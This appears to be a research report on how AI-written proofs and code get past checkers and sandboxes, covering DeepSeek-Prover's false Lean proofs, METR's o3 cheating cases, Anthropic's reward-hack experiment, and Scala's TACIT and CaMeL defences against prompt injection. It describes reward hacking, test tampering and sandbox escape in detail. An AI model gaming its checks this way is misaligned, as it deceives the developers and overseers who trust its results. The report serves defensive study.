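Ren and colleagues tested their models on PutnamBench, a collection of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition. The larger model solved 49. The smaller one solved 13 that the larger one had missed, for a combined total of 62. The researchers noticed that the smaller model's proofs often used functions concerning the sizes of sets, which the larger model did not use. They described this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

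The scores contained another sign that something was wrong. Each model could either write a proof directly or reason in words first. With 1,024 attempts per problem, reasoning first raised the larger model's score from 16 to 49 but lowered the smaller model's from 23 to 11. The drop could have had a cause other than cheating, but it was a good reason to read the smaller model's proofs.

Jiang (2025) opened a public discussion, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on 30 April, the day of the release. The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out that both printed proofs used the search command and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Within hours, other participants confirmed that the proofs were incomplete.

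Zhu at first thought that the model had stumbled on one fault in the checking program and that a second, similar bug in Lean was a coincidence. A day later he found that the functions for set sizes helped to hide the missing step. He took back much of what he had written and came to think that the smaller model had discovered and exploited a bug. *LeanTree* (2025) likewise suggests that the smaller model may have beaten the larger one on some problems because only the smaller one had learned to exploit the bug.

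### How many results were affected

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three false proofs, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the same figure. Two are the printed solutions to Putnam problems, and the third is for a problem in miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly school-level problems.

DeepSeek had published 439 miniF2F solutions, so volunteers could recheck them, and only this one relied on the bug. It belonged to the half of miniF2F that DeepSeek had used in training. The company's main result, 88.9% on the other half, did not depend on it.

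All 49 of the larger model's Putnam solutions also held up when George Tsoukalas, who checks submissions to PutnamBench, tested them with a stricter program called SafeVerify. In June 2025 he lowered the score to 47 because mistakes in two of the formal statements had made those problems too easy. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a rival prover, uses the corrected figure.

DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025 and, according to participants in Jiang's discussion, acknowledged that the smaller model had used the bug to pass several Putnam problems, which cast doubt on that model's 13 extra solutions. The company also removed the false miniF2F solution from its download and lowered one entry in a table of the larger model's results from 18 solved problems to 17. In the revised paper, DeepSeek says the trick did not appear in the larger model's output, but the changed entry suggests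 that the larger model had also produced at least one false proof.

Rute was surprised that the models had not used the trick more often, since it could "solve" almost anything. Another participant suggested that DeepSeek had not trained them for long enough. The trick also required two elements in the same proof, and neither was rewarded on its own. With longer training against the same checker, the models might well have used it far more.

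Correcting the paper did not change the model that people had already downloaded. In August 2026, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reported another false proof by the smaller model, for a 1997 Putnam problem. The proof compiled and passed a scan for placeholders. The researchers then had Lean list the axioms the proof used, and these included the one that stands for a missing proof. When they deleted the search command, the proof no longer compiled.

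### Stricter checks

Rute compared the checks that DeepSeek could have used. Two would have caught the false proofs, and two would have missed them.

| Check | Result for the false proofs |
|---|---|
| Compile the file and look for errors | No errors |
| Ask Lean which axioms the theorem uses | Lean answers that there is no such theorem |
| Send all recorded theorems through the kernel again | No errors, because Lean recorded nothing |
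| Compare the result with a file that lists the expected theorem | The theorem is missing |

A program Rob Lewis had written to mark students' homework makes the last comparison, and it caught the false miniF2F proof when Morrison tried it. Rerunning the kernel is usually the strictest of the four checks, but it can only confirm that the recorded theorems are correct. Someone also has to check that the intended theorem is among them.

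Practice has changed since then. SafeVerify and the later official tool, Comparator, compare each submission with the intended statement. *LeanTree* bans the search command by default. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the company AxiomMath published its solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition with a command that lets anyone check them with SafeVerify.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest checks during training as well as in the final evaluation. Strict checking at the end can remove false proofs from the results, but by then the model has learned to write them and the developers have paid for the training. Strict checking is slower, however, so developers who use it in training get fewer attempts for the same money.

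In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, proposed that developers assume their checker has flaws and add statements known to be false to the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one of these statements, it must have a flaw. Another version includes both a statement and its negation, since at most one of them should pass. But developers who discard every model caught this way might end up with a model that cheats only on true statements.

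Rute replied that a model might not even attempt an obviously false statement. He also doubted that bugs were inevitable, because a small, heavily inspected checker would leave a model little to exploit except a flaw in the kernel. Models found several such flaws in the summer of 2026, so GasStationManager's assumption now looks safer. False statements also take little effort to add.

A second suggestion was to have another model read each proof without access to Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, using the false miniF2F proof. Both models noticed that the search command left a gap. But they also rejected a valid proof that depended on a long computation, and a reviewer that makes this mistake during training would penalise honest work. Both models date from spring 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

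### Cheating in ordinary coding tasks

When a model learns to write ordinary programs, its score usually comes from tests instead of a proof checker. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at research engineering tasks and in 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. The model could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks but usually not in the others, which may explain part of the difference. METR tested finished models, so these figures don't measure how often cheating earned rewards during training. Newer models may also behave quite differently.

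In one of METR's examples, o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, its code searched the call stack, found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. A challenger escaped from pysandbox in a similar way in 2013. In both cases, the untrusted code shared a Python process with values it was not supposed to access.

In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers described an experiment with three other cheats. In the first, the program returns an object that compares as equal to everything, so it matches any expected answer. In the second, the program exits with a success code before the tests have run. Both use ordinary features of the language. The third tampers with the tests by changing how the testing software reports its results. The researchers had given the model documents describing such cheats before they trained it on coding tasks where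 the cheats worked. The experiment therefore shows that training can reinforce a known cheat, but it is weak evidence that a model would discover one unaided.

METR's totals combine every kind of cheat, so they do not show what share used a feature of the language and what share edited the tests. The two need different defences. Making the test files read-only stops a model from editing them but has no effect on an object with a rigged equality test. In Python, comparing two objects can run code that belongs to one of them, so a scoring program that compares the model's object with the right answer may let the model's code decide the result. It is safer to run the model's program in a separate process, accept only plain data such as numbers and text, and compare the data outside that process. The scoring program must also treat a missing answer as a failure, or a program that exits early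 will still pass.

A process boundary is not always enough either. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models that hacked into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 had first got past a restricted network environment, not a language sandbox.

### A bet on expert reviewers

The false proofs from DeepSeek's models were easy to recognise once somebody read them. After the Lean kernel bugs of summer 2026, two specialists in formal verification made a public bet on whether a later false proof will be harder to spot. The loser will give $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

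The bet is about whether somebody will, within a year, post a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on the proof and discuss it publicly, and the flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the formal statement.

A researcher with a background in security and formal methods is betting that some models will learn to cheat Lean during training. Reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, the researcher argues, and AI companies have a financial incentive to train on theorem proving because it suits automatic scoring better than almost any other task. The researcher also expects the cheats to become harder for people to recognise as models improve. Experience in security makes the researcher doubt that any list of possible attacks is complete, since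 some of the most surprising attacks have exploited the physics of memory chips, much as Govindavajhala and Appel did with their applet.

The programmer on the other side of the bet writes and reviews extensions to Lean, and also expects more soundness bugs and more models that cheat. The two sides disagree about whether a cheat can survive inspection by experts with good tools. A false proof that the kernel accepts usually looks wrong when someone examines it another way. For example, the faulty data type in the false Collatz proof causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source. Code that interferes with Lean's own processing has to call distinctive functions, which a reviewer can search for. Reviewers can also load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and study it without running any of the model's code.

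The programmer is more worried about the size of proofs. A trick in a short proof is easy to find, but a model could hide one in 100 million lines. Genuine proofs, such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, are already long enough for this to matter.

The programmer seems to have the better argument about bugs in Lean. The report that isolated the bug came three days after the Collatz proof was published, but reviewers could apparently tell that the proof was not legitimate. Lean has since gained verified kernels, which the programmer had mentioned only as a hope. But the bet also covers mistakes in the formal statement, which a verified kernel does not prevent and which the programmer admits to having considered less. If the researcher wins, it will probably be because a theorem did not mean what its readers thought. That would be a serious problem for mathematics, but it would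 not show that a model had broken the checker.

### Evidence for how a model found a flaw

A model can learn an exploit in training or find it through a deliberate search, so the exploit alone may not show how the model arrived at it. Training records would be the best evidence. If the model learned the cheat in training, early versions should hardly ever produce it, the records should contain an attempt that used it and earned a reward, and later versions should use it more often. Developers could also repeat the training with the checker repaired. A learned habit should then not develop, whereas a model that can search for flaws would keep that ability.

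Ren and colleagues gave no such records, but the available evidence suggests that the model learned to exploit the bug during training. Xin had not seen the search command in any proof from the previous prover, whose proofs DeepSeek had checked in the same way. The bug was apparently unreported, so the model is unlikely to have read about it. The false proofs also consist of everyday commands, which a model could easily combine by chance. The smaller model may not have discovered the bug itself, because DeepSeek trained it partly on attempts collected from the larger model.

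A deliberate search should leave other traces. The model may read the checker's source code, submit small experiments to see how it responds, or discuss the checker's flaw in its written reasoning. Its exploit may also use features that no ordinary proof needs. For example, the false Collatz proof had to send a definition directly to the kernel, which a model would be unlikely to do by accident.

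Written reasoning is less reliable than the other traces. Rute suggested that DeepSeek's model might have treated the search command as a legitimate step, so its reasoning would not mention a flaw. When the model wrote proofs directly, it produced little or no reasoning. A model that has learned to hide a cheat could also leave it out of its reasoning.

With more capable models, the two explanations can both be true. A model in training may deliberately search for a flaw during one attempt, and if the flaw earns a reward, training makes such searches more common. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff requested the searches that found all three Lean flaws the company reported in August 2026, or whether models found some of them while trying to earn rewards. If staff requested the search, repairing the checker may be enough. If the model learned the cheat in training, its developers also have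 to retrain or replace the model, because it may keep using the cheat wherever an old checker is still running and has been rewarded for behaviour that could lead it to another flaw.

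## Scala's safe mode for code written by agents

Martin Odersky, who created Scala, and his colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL have built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types), a language sandbox for code from models that may be hostile. It is the most developed recent attempt to confine a model with a type system. An agent that uses TACIT writes short Scala programs instead of calling its tools one at a time. TACIT runs only the programs that pass the Scala compiler's checks, and they can reach files, the network and other software only through TACIT's library.

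TACIT addresses a kind of data leak that a container cannot prevent. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare confidential contracts, and the agent uses a model in the cloud. The agent has to read the contracts and send messages to its model, so a container must allow both. If a message includes text from a contract, the contract has leaked. Odersky and colleagues point out that this leak is a flow of data between two permitted operations, so it never crosses the container's boundary.

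### How capture checking works

A capability in Scala is an ordinary value, such as an open file. Capture checking, an experimental feature of the Scala 3 compiler, records in a value's type which capabilities the value may use. For example, if f is a file, this function writes a piece of text to it:

`(s: String) => f.write(s)`

The function has this type:

`String ->{f} Unit`

Here `String` is the type of the input, and `Unit` means that the function returns nothing useful. The part in braces is the capture set, which lists every capability the function may use. A function with an empty capture set is called pure, and its type is written `String -> Unit`.

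A program may use a value with a smaller capture set where the compiler accepts a larger one, but not the reverse. It can therefore use a pure function anywhere, but it can't use a function that writes to f where the compiler requires a pure one.

TACIT uses this rule to protect secrets. When a program reads a file that the user has marked as classified, it receives the text inside a wrapper that it cannot open. The wrapper's "map" operation applies a function, which must be pure, to the hidden text and wraps the result. A program can count the letters in a contract and get a wrapped number, but it cannot copy the contract to f, because the function would need f in its capture set and the compiler would reject it. The function cannot print the text either, because printing also requires a capability.

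If the program prints the wrapper, the agent sees only a row of asterisks, while the user's terminal shows the contents. For work that needs a language model, such as summarising a contract, the library can pass the wrapped text to a separate model that the user trusts, usually one on the user's machine, and return the summary in a wrapper too.

Capture sets also control how long a permission lasts. To access a directory, a program has to supply the block of code that will use it, and the permission ends when the block finishes. The block cannot extend the permission by returning a function that holds it, because the function's type would have to name a capability that does not exist outside the block.

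### The six restrictions of safe mode

Several features of full Scala can prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. Safe mode is a subset of the language without those features. Mazur announced it in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* as an experimental option for agent-generated or otherwise untrusted code. The table matches safe mode's six restrictions, which Scala's *Safe Mode* explains, to the ways language sandboxes fail.

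| Restriction | Route it closes |
|---|---|
| No unchecked casts or pattern matches | Escape hatches that could hide a capability behind another type |
| No features from the module for unsafe operations on capabilities | Escape hatches that switch off tracking |
| No annotations that tell the compiler to skip a check | Escape hatches that silence the compiler |
| No reflection at run time | Reflection |
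| Capture checking always on, including for changes to data | Effects missing from a function's type |
| Global objects only if they are themselves safe | Library code that acts without a capability |

TACIT's version of the fifth restriction also requires explicit nulls, which keep null, the value behind Scala's 2016 unsoundness, out of ordinary types. Otherwise, the restrictions do nothing about unsoundness bugs. They forbid the features that are unsafe by design, but they cannot help if the compiler applies its own rules incorrectly.

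The restriction on global objects is stricter than Java's restricted packages because it permits only listed library code instead of blocking listed code. But the list includes almost all of Scala's main standard package, and the developers hide dangerous members of permitted components one by one. This hiding is still a blacklist, so it protects the host only if the developers notice every dangerous member.

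Some library code has to use unsafe features. For example, a cache that remembers a function's results changes hidden data whenever it stores one, but this is harmless if the cache contains nothing else. A programmer can mark such code "assumeSafe" to let guests call it, but must make sure that it is safe. The mark is the same kind of promise as Safe Haskell's "Trustworthy" label, except that guests cannot use it on their own code, as VirtusLab's *safe scala an introduction* explains.

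Safe mode also does not restrict the objects that a host deliberately passes to a guest, and these objects can come from any module. If one of them has a function that does too much, the guest can use it as a confused deputy.

### What TACIT trusts

Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler (including capture checking and safe mode), TACIT's library, the runtime that executes the checked code, and the optional local model. They do not trust the cloud model, which may be "a fully cooperating attacker". They also distrust the agent's software, every program it submits, and everything it reads from files, web pages and tools. Hostile text may still influence the agent, but the programs it writes in response must pass the same checks.

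It is sensible to assume that the model may be hostile, but this makes trust in the compiler harder to justify, because a hostile model can search for a program that the compiler wrongly accepts. The threat model assumes that no such program exists or that the model cannot find one, and the guarantee holds only if that is true.

### The experiments

To test security, the researchers gave agents a sample software project with a directory of secrets, including access keys and classified documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Some injections imitated system messages or error reports, some included a claim that the secrets were only test data, and others included ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files. The researchers added 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets, openly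 in five and under a pretext in six. They ran each model through all 131 trials both with and without the wrapper around secrets.

With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked no secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 leaked none in 91.6%. Most leaks happened when users themselves asked for secrets. MiniMax revealed them 8 times out of 11 and Claude twice.

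The agents could still work with the wrapper. On the 120 trials with ordinary tasks, Claude completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Claude's gap comes from their setup, since Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo, a public prompt injection benchmark set in four simulated workplaces. Across two models and 1,926 injection trials, AgentDojo counted one attack as successful. The user had asked for a booking at one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo's scoring program checked only whether the second hotel's name appeared. TACIT's policy allows an agent to show public reviews to the user, so this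 was not a hole in the type system.

Agents performed about as well writing Scala as they did using ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax repaired 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. In the customer service tests, the models had to revise at most 8% of their programs after the compiler rejected them. These results are good evidence that models can work in a strictly typed language, even though capture checking is too new to appear often in their training data.

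### Nobody asked a model to attack the compiler

Odersky and colleagues write that the type checker rejected unsafe programs even when the agent tried to get around the restrictions, but they describe no trial in which a model was asked to look for a flaw in the compiler. The attacks tried to persuade an agent to reveal secrets, and the agent then wrote a straightforward program to do so. The rejected programs printed in the paper include two with mistakes that an honest programmer could make. One returned file handles from the block that had opened them, and the other left a capability out of a parameter's type.

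The perfect score is therefore very weak evidence of how the compiler would withstand a deliberate search for flaws. No agent was looking for one, so every trial with the wrapper would almost certainly have ended without a leak even if the compiler had an obscure flaw. Even against ordinary attempts, the wrapper had few chances to make a difference, since only 13 of the 262 trials without it ended in a leak.

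Models of that generation could already find flaws in type checkers when asked. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, which has the same version number as the Claude model in these trials, found flaws in Rocq's type checker. A similar search of the Scala compiler would test TACIT much better than more prompt injections would.

No independent attempt to break safe mode appears to have been published. In April, Karp (2026) posted *Scala 3 capabilities*, a message about the paper, to a mailing list for capability specialists. Mark Miller, whose work on capabilities TACIT builds on, said he was hopeful and that in formal methods for security "you absolutely do not want to sacrifice soundness". Most of the discussion was about whether programmers would understand the error messages, and nobody reported trying to escape safe mode. Attackers gave vm2 and pysandbox far more attention, so TACIT's lack of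 known escapes is not yet a reason to think it is stronger than they were.

### Proofs and bugs

The theory behind capture checking is stronger than Java's was. Researchers have proved its core type system sound and checked the proofs by machine. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the core so that a type can exclude a whole kind of capability instead of naming capabilities one by one. Its proof, fully checked in Lean, covers both types and effects. Unlike proofs by progress and preservation, which follow each step of a program's execution, it deals directly with the program's final result.

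None of these proofs covers safe mode. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a further proof is needed to show that safe mode prevents code from forging capabilities and pure functions from having effects. They suggest that someone could prove the "assumeSafe" boundary sound the way RustBelt did for Rust's unsafe code. Like RustBelt's, such a proof would not cover the actual compiler.

The compiler has already had dangerous bugs in how it tracks capabilities. In the forum thread *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a user reported that the compiler had accepted a function whose type left out some of the capabilities the function held. The reply confirmed the bug and added that the compiler would even have accepted the function as pure. The thread shows that a development version from 29 December 2025 rejected the program, so the fix came before the release of safe mode. But the user had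 found the bug by accident while writing a small program about random numbers, and apologised for running into so many unusual cases. A model that searches for such bugs would probably find more.

*Fix secondary constructor capture checking* (Odersky, 17 April 2026) proposes a repair for another bug, in which some ways of creating an object lost the capabilities passed to it. The release notes for a test version of Scala 3.8.4 list two sets of changes to safe mode and many more to capture checking. Some of these changes concern convenience or crashes rather than soundness, and frequent repairs are normal in a young feature. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable".

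A bug that loses track of a capability is less serious than an unchecked cast in Rust. The JVM still checks types when the program runs, so the guest cannot forge references or read arbitrary memory. TACIT's library also checks at run time that each file is inside the permitted directory and each network address is on the permitted list. The guest could therefore misuse only permissions it already had.

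That would still be enough to steal a contract. The JVM does not track capture sets, so a pure function and a function that writes to a file are the same kind of object at runtime. TACIT's central guarantee therefore depends entirely on a check that the compiler makes once, before the program runs. If the compiler wrongly accepts a function that writes to a file as pure, the wrapper will pass it the secret text, and nothing will stop it from writing that text to a file the agent can read.

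### Leaks outside the guarantee

Even without bugs, TACIT's guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing or through a program's failure to finish. Timing one call to "map" may reveal only one bit, which is harmless in most contracts, but an agent can call "map" many times, and an access key may be only a few hundred bits long.

External programs are a more practical weakness. Once a guest starts one, the type system no longer applies, and only the user's list of permitted commands protects the host. Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of specific safe commands, such as sbt, Scala's build tool. But sbt runs code from the project it builds, so it is safe only if the agent cannot change that code. For important uses, Odersky and colleagues advise adding an operating system sandbox.

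Exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program, could carry information too. Scala does not track them in types because too many ordinary operations, such as dividing by zero, can cause them. Instead, the host wraps the guest's code in an operation called Try, which turns an exception into an ordinary value that the host can inspect or hide. *Capture checking and lateral escape of Labels* describes how Try can also catch a deliberate jump out of a block of code, so that the jump is silently lost. This makes a program give wrong results but does not in itself leak a secret.

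Finally, the types limit what a program may do, but they don't ensure that it does what the user wanted. An agent with permission to delete files in a directory can still delete the wrong ones.

### LACUNA

Most of the same group went on to build *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gives model-written code a larger role. In TACIT, the agent's code runs separately from the software that controls the agent. *LACUNA* instead lets a programmer leave a gap in an ordinary Scala program, with a description of the task and the type of the result. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks this code as if the programmer had written it there, and the code can contain further gaps for models to fill.

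The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number, but its code returns a sentence. Python would normally change the balance before anyone noticed the mistake. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100 and the model can try again.

This protects against mistakes, but it also lets a hostile model test the compiler repeatedly without leaving a trace in the program's data. A flaw found this way would probably be more useful to an attacker than one in TACIT, because LACUNA loads the model's code into the running host program. The code can use whatever variables and functions are in scope at the gap, so the programmer has to keep that scope small. Capture checking is optional in LACUNA, and without safe mode the model's code can use reflection or start other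 programs. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend turning safe mode on.

LACUNA's checks gave the expected result on all of the roughly 400 tested combinations of host code and model-style code, some of it containing errors that agents commonly make. As with TACIT, the tests covered known mistakes and were not a search for new flaws.

LACUNA reduced performance on ordinary work more than TACIT did. On 392 customer service tasks, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with normal tool calls. That gap of 14 points would matter to most companies, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". A smaller Google model solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with normal tool calls. It made little progress on the telecom tasks because the compiler rejected 89% of its code.

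### Enforcing the rules at run time with CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, protects against similar attacks without relying on a type checker. One model plans the work, another extracts information from untrusted data, and a custom interpreter runs the plan. The interpreter accepts only a small subset of Python and labels data as the program runs, to track where each value came from and enforce the rules for its use.

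Odersky and colleagues compare CaMeL with their own system, TACIT, and favour TACIT. CaMeL's programs cannot define functions, whereas TACIT's can use almost all of Scala. They also argue that CaMeL loses its labels once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, while TACIT never puts classified text there. However, an interpreter for a small part of Python should be much easier to inspect than the Scala compiler. It can also apply its rules to what the program actually does, so a programming trick that gets past a type checker would not automatically get past the interpreter.

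The AgentDojo results below come from the two EPFL papers, which took CaMeL's figures from the CaMeL paper. The middle columns give the share of user tasks completed.

| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
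| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high, LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

All three systems stopped nearly every attack. Zhao and colleagues explain that LACUNA cannot stop an attacker from persuading a model to misuse a permission its task requires, and they consider its eight failures consistent with this limit. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed more tasks than TACIT in all four settings and led by more than 28 points in the workspace setting, though Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's usefulness as comparable to CaMeL's. With Gemini, each system did better in two settings. AgentDojo's attacks target the models, so the table does not show whether Scala's compiler or CaMeL's interpreter would better withstand a search for flaws.

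The types and a process boundary protect against different things, and a host can use both. VirtusLab, a company that works on Scala, writes that a program in safe mode is "guaranteed to execute safely" once it compiles, but also suggests adding a sandbox. If the compiler has a flaw, a container can still protect the rest of the machine, but it cannot protect a contract from an agent that is allowed to read it and contact its model. This difference may soon matter outside the laboratory. Scala Days' *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* describes CapybaraClaw, an agent for production use that EPFL and VirtusLab are building on top of TACIT.

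## What the cases share and how large the risk is

Each of the systems in this table promised that code would stay within certain rules, whoever or whatever wrote it.

| Case | Promise | Part that failed | Source of the discoveries | Number and period | Second barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java applets | Nothing beyond the applet's permissions | Mostly the library | Human researchers and attackers | 61 distinct exploits, for flaws from 2003 to 2013 | None inside the process |
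| Java's source language | No value of the wrong type | Type rules combined with null | Study of a soundness proof | One hole, open for 12 years | Held: the JVM's run-time casts |
| Rust | No memory errors without unsafe code | Lifetime rules | Programmers' bug reports | At least two holes since 2015 | None after compilation |
| vm2 | Only what the host allows | Filters on objects and modules | Outside researchers | At least 45 advisories in 2026 | Only where the host added one |
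| Wasmtime | Only the guest's own memory and imports | Mostly the compilers | AI search by the maintainers | 11 flaws in three weeks, then three more critical ones by December | Partly held: default settings blocked one critical flaw |
| Rocq | No proof of a false statement | Type checker | AI search with expert tips | Seven flaws in 72 hours of compute | Nobody tested one |
| Lean | No proof of a false statement | Kernel and nearby code | Mostly people using AI | Eight flaws, with fixes inside 31 days | Mostly held: export and a second checker stop all but one |
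| DeepSeek's prover | Reward only for complete proofs | Lean's messages and probably the program that read them | A model in training | One bug, at least three false proofs | None, but readers noticed within a day |
| TACIT | No leak of classified text | Nothing known | Nobody has searched | None known | Untested |

The theory usually held, as WebAssembly's soundness theorem did, and the failure was in a compiler, a library, a list of forbidden modules or a scoring program. Java's source language and Rust are the exceptions, because the flaw there was in how the typing rules themselves combined.

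Several of the discoveries came from comparing two accounts of the same system. Amin and Tate compared a proof with the language it described, and Trail of Bits found two Lean evaluators that disagreed. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, seems to have found its bug by trial and error.

A second barrier helped most when it worked differently from the first. The JVM's run-time casts caught the Java compiler's mistake, whereas nanoda once made the same mistake as Lean's official kernel, which does nearly the same job.

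The number of known flaws also depended heavily on how hard people had looked. Lean's official kernel had no known flaws after a search in March 2026, but it had eight by late August. TACIT's clean record is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. A useful estimate therefore has to relate the number of flaws to the effort put into finding them.

### A simple model of discovery

Suppose that a search finds flaws at a rate of r per unit of effort, and let E be the total effort. Divide E into n small slices, each with a chance of rE/n of producing a flaw. The chance that every slice is blank is (1 − rE/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rE) as the slices get smaller. The chance of finding at least one flaw is therefore

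P = 1 − exp(−rE).

Three of the cases supply numbers for r:

| Case | Record | r | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bypasses of the Java sandbox | 56 over 11 years | 5.1 a year | 35% in a month |
| Proofs of False in Rocq | 7 in 72 hours of compute | 0.097 an hour | 90% in 24 hours |
| Critical flaws in Wasmtime | 2 in three weeks | 0.67 a week | 49% in a week |

The rows do not rank the systems because they use different units of effort. Java's unit is a year of searching by everyone, Rocq's is an hour of one model's compute, and Wasmtime's is a week of work by a team with several AI agents.

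The Java average also combines a burst of discoveries in 2012 and 2013 with slower years. Of the 87 exploits that Holzinger and colleagues collected, 52 came from Security Explorations, which did much of its Java work in those two years. If the same share of the 56 complete bypasses dates from then, there were about 17 a year during the burst and 2.5 a year otherwise. The chance of a new bypass in a given month would have been 75% during the burst and 19% outside it.

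Rocq's rate is based on only seven flaws. By the usual statistical formula for rare events, a true rate anywhere from 0.04 to 0.2 flaws an hour could easily have produced seven, so the chance of finding a flaw in 24 hours is between 61% and 99%. Even 61% is far above the chance at the old pace of one flaw a year, which is less than 1% over three days.

The model does not fit the Wasmtime results. The team found all eleven flaws in the first two weeks, or 5.5 a week, and none in the third. Had the earlier rate continued, the chance of finding none that week would have been exp(−5.5), or about 0.4%, so the rate must have fallen.

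### Why a burst of old bugs does not last

The flaws found in March and April had built up over years. Once a new kind of search has found the existing flaws it can detect, it can find more only after developers introduce them.

The model can allow for this by giving each flaw i its own rate, λᵢ. After effort E, a flaw is still undiscovered with probability exp(−λᵢE), so the overall discovery rate is the sum of λᵢ exp(−λᵢE) over all flaws. The easy flaws make up most of this sum at first but contribute almost nothing once E is large.

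Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has ten easy flaws, which a search finds at a rate of 1 a week each, and ten hard ones, which it finds at 0.02 a week each. The search will find six or seven flaws in its first week. By the sixth week it will find only about one a month, although nearly nine of the hard flaws remain. The team might reasonably stop then, believing that the program is almost clean.

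If a stronger model finds each hard flaw at a rate of 0.5 a week, it would find three or four in its first week. The search would be productive again even though the program had not changed.

This seems to have happened to Lean. In the summer, newer models helped find flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had not found in March, including at least one that probably already existed then. Different people ran the searches, so the newer models may not fully account for the difference.

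The search of Wasmtime missed at least one critical flaw. It may have stopped producing new findings so quickly partly because its agents kept returning to the same ideas. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of their model a different file to reduce the risk of finding the same bug hundreds of times. The Bytecode Alliance described its search tools as still at an early stage, so better tools could also have made the search productive again without a better model.

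Rocq may be another example. On 24 August, Red Hat (2026) recorded a flaw that allows a proof of False because a check can stay off in the kernel after Rocq reports that it is back on. The record does not make clear whether this is one of the seven flaws from March or a new one.

### Research on whether bugs run out

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla pointed out that finding and patching holes improves software only if it noticeably reduces the number left for attackers. His data could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, and he saw no convincing decline in that rate for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0.

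Ozment and Schechter objected in *Milk or Wine* (2006) that Rescorla's database did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, and traced each flaw through the history of the source code. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 (62%) were already in the May 1998 version with which the study began.

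Reports of those old flaws did decline, from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The researchers tried seven statistical models, and one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the rate fell from 0.051 flaws a day at the start to 0.024 at the end. By the formula above, the chance of at least one new report in 30 days fell from 78% to 51%. By the model's estimate, people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42.

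This is good evidence that bugs can run out, but only slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws. The study also counted reports without knowing how many people were looking or how skilled they were. This matters because Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of security fixes for Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. A drop in fixes or reports may therefore mean that fewer people were working.

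Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 flaws in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, and added nine years of Firefox with 1,630 flaws. The number of remaining flaws was shrinking in both, but recent developers were not necessarily writing safer code than earlier ones, so new code keeps adding flaws. Firefox's JavaScript engine, which confines code from websites, had more flaws than any other part of the browser.

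In 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported a flaw in a networking feature that OpenBSD's developers added in 1998. The flaw let an attacker crash the machine remotely, and it had remained there through almost three decades of human attention at a project known for its security. Claude Mythos Preview found it in a set of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

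#### The cost of searching harder

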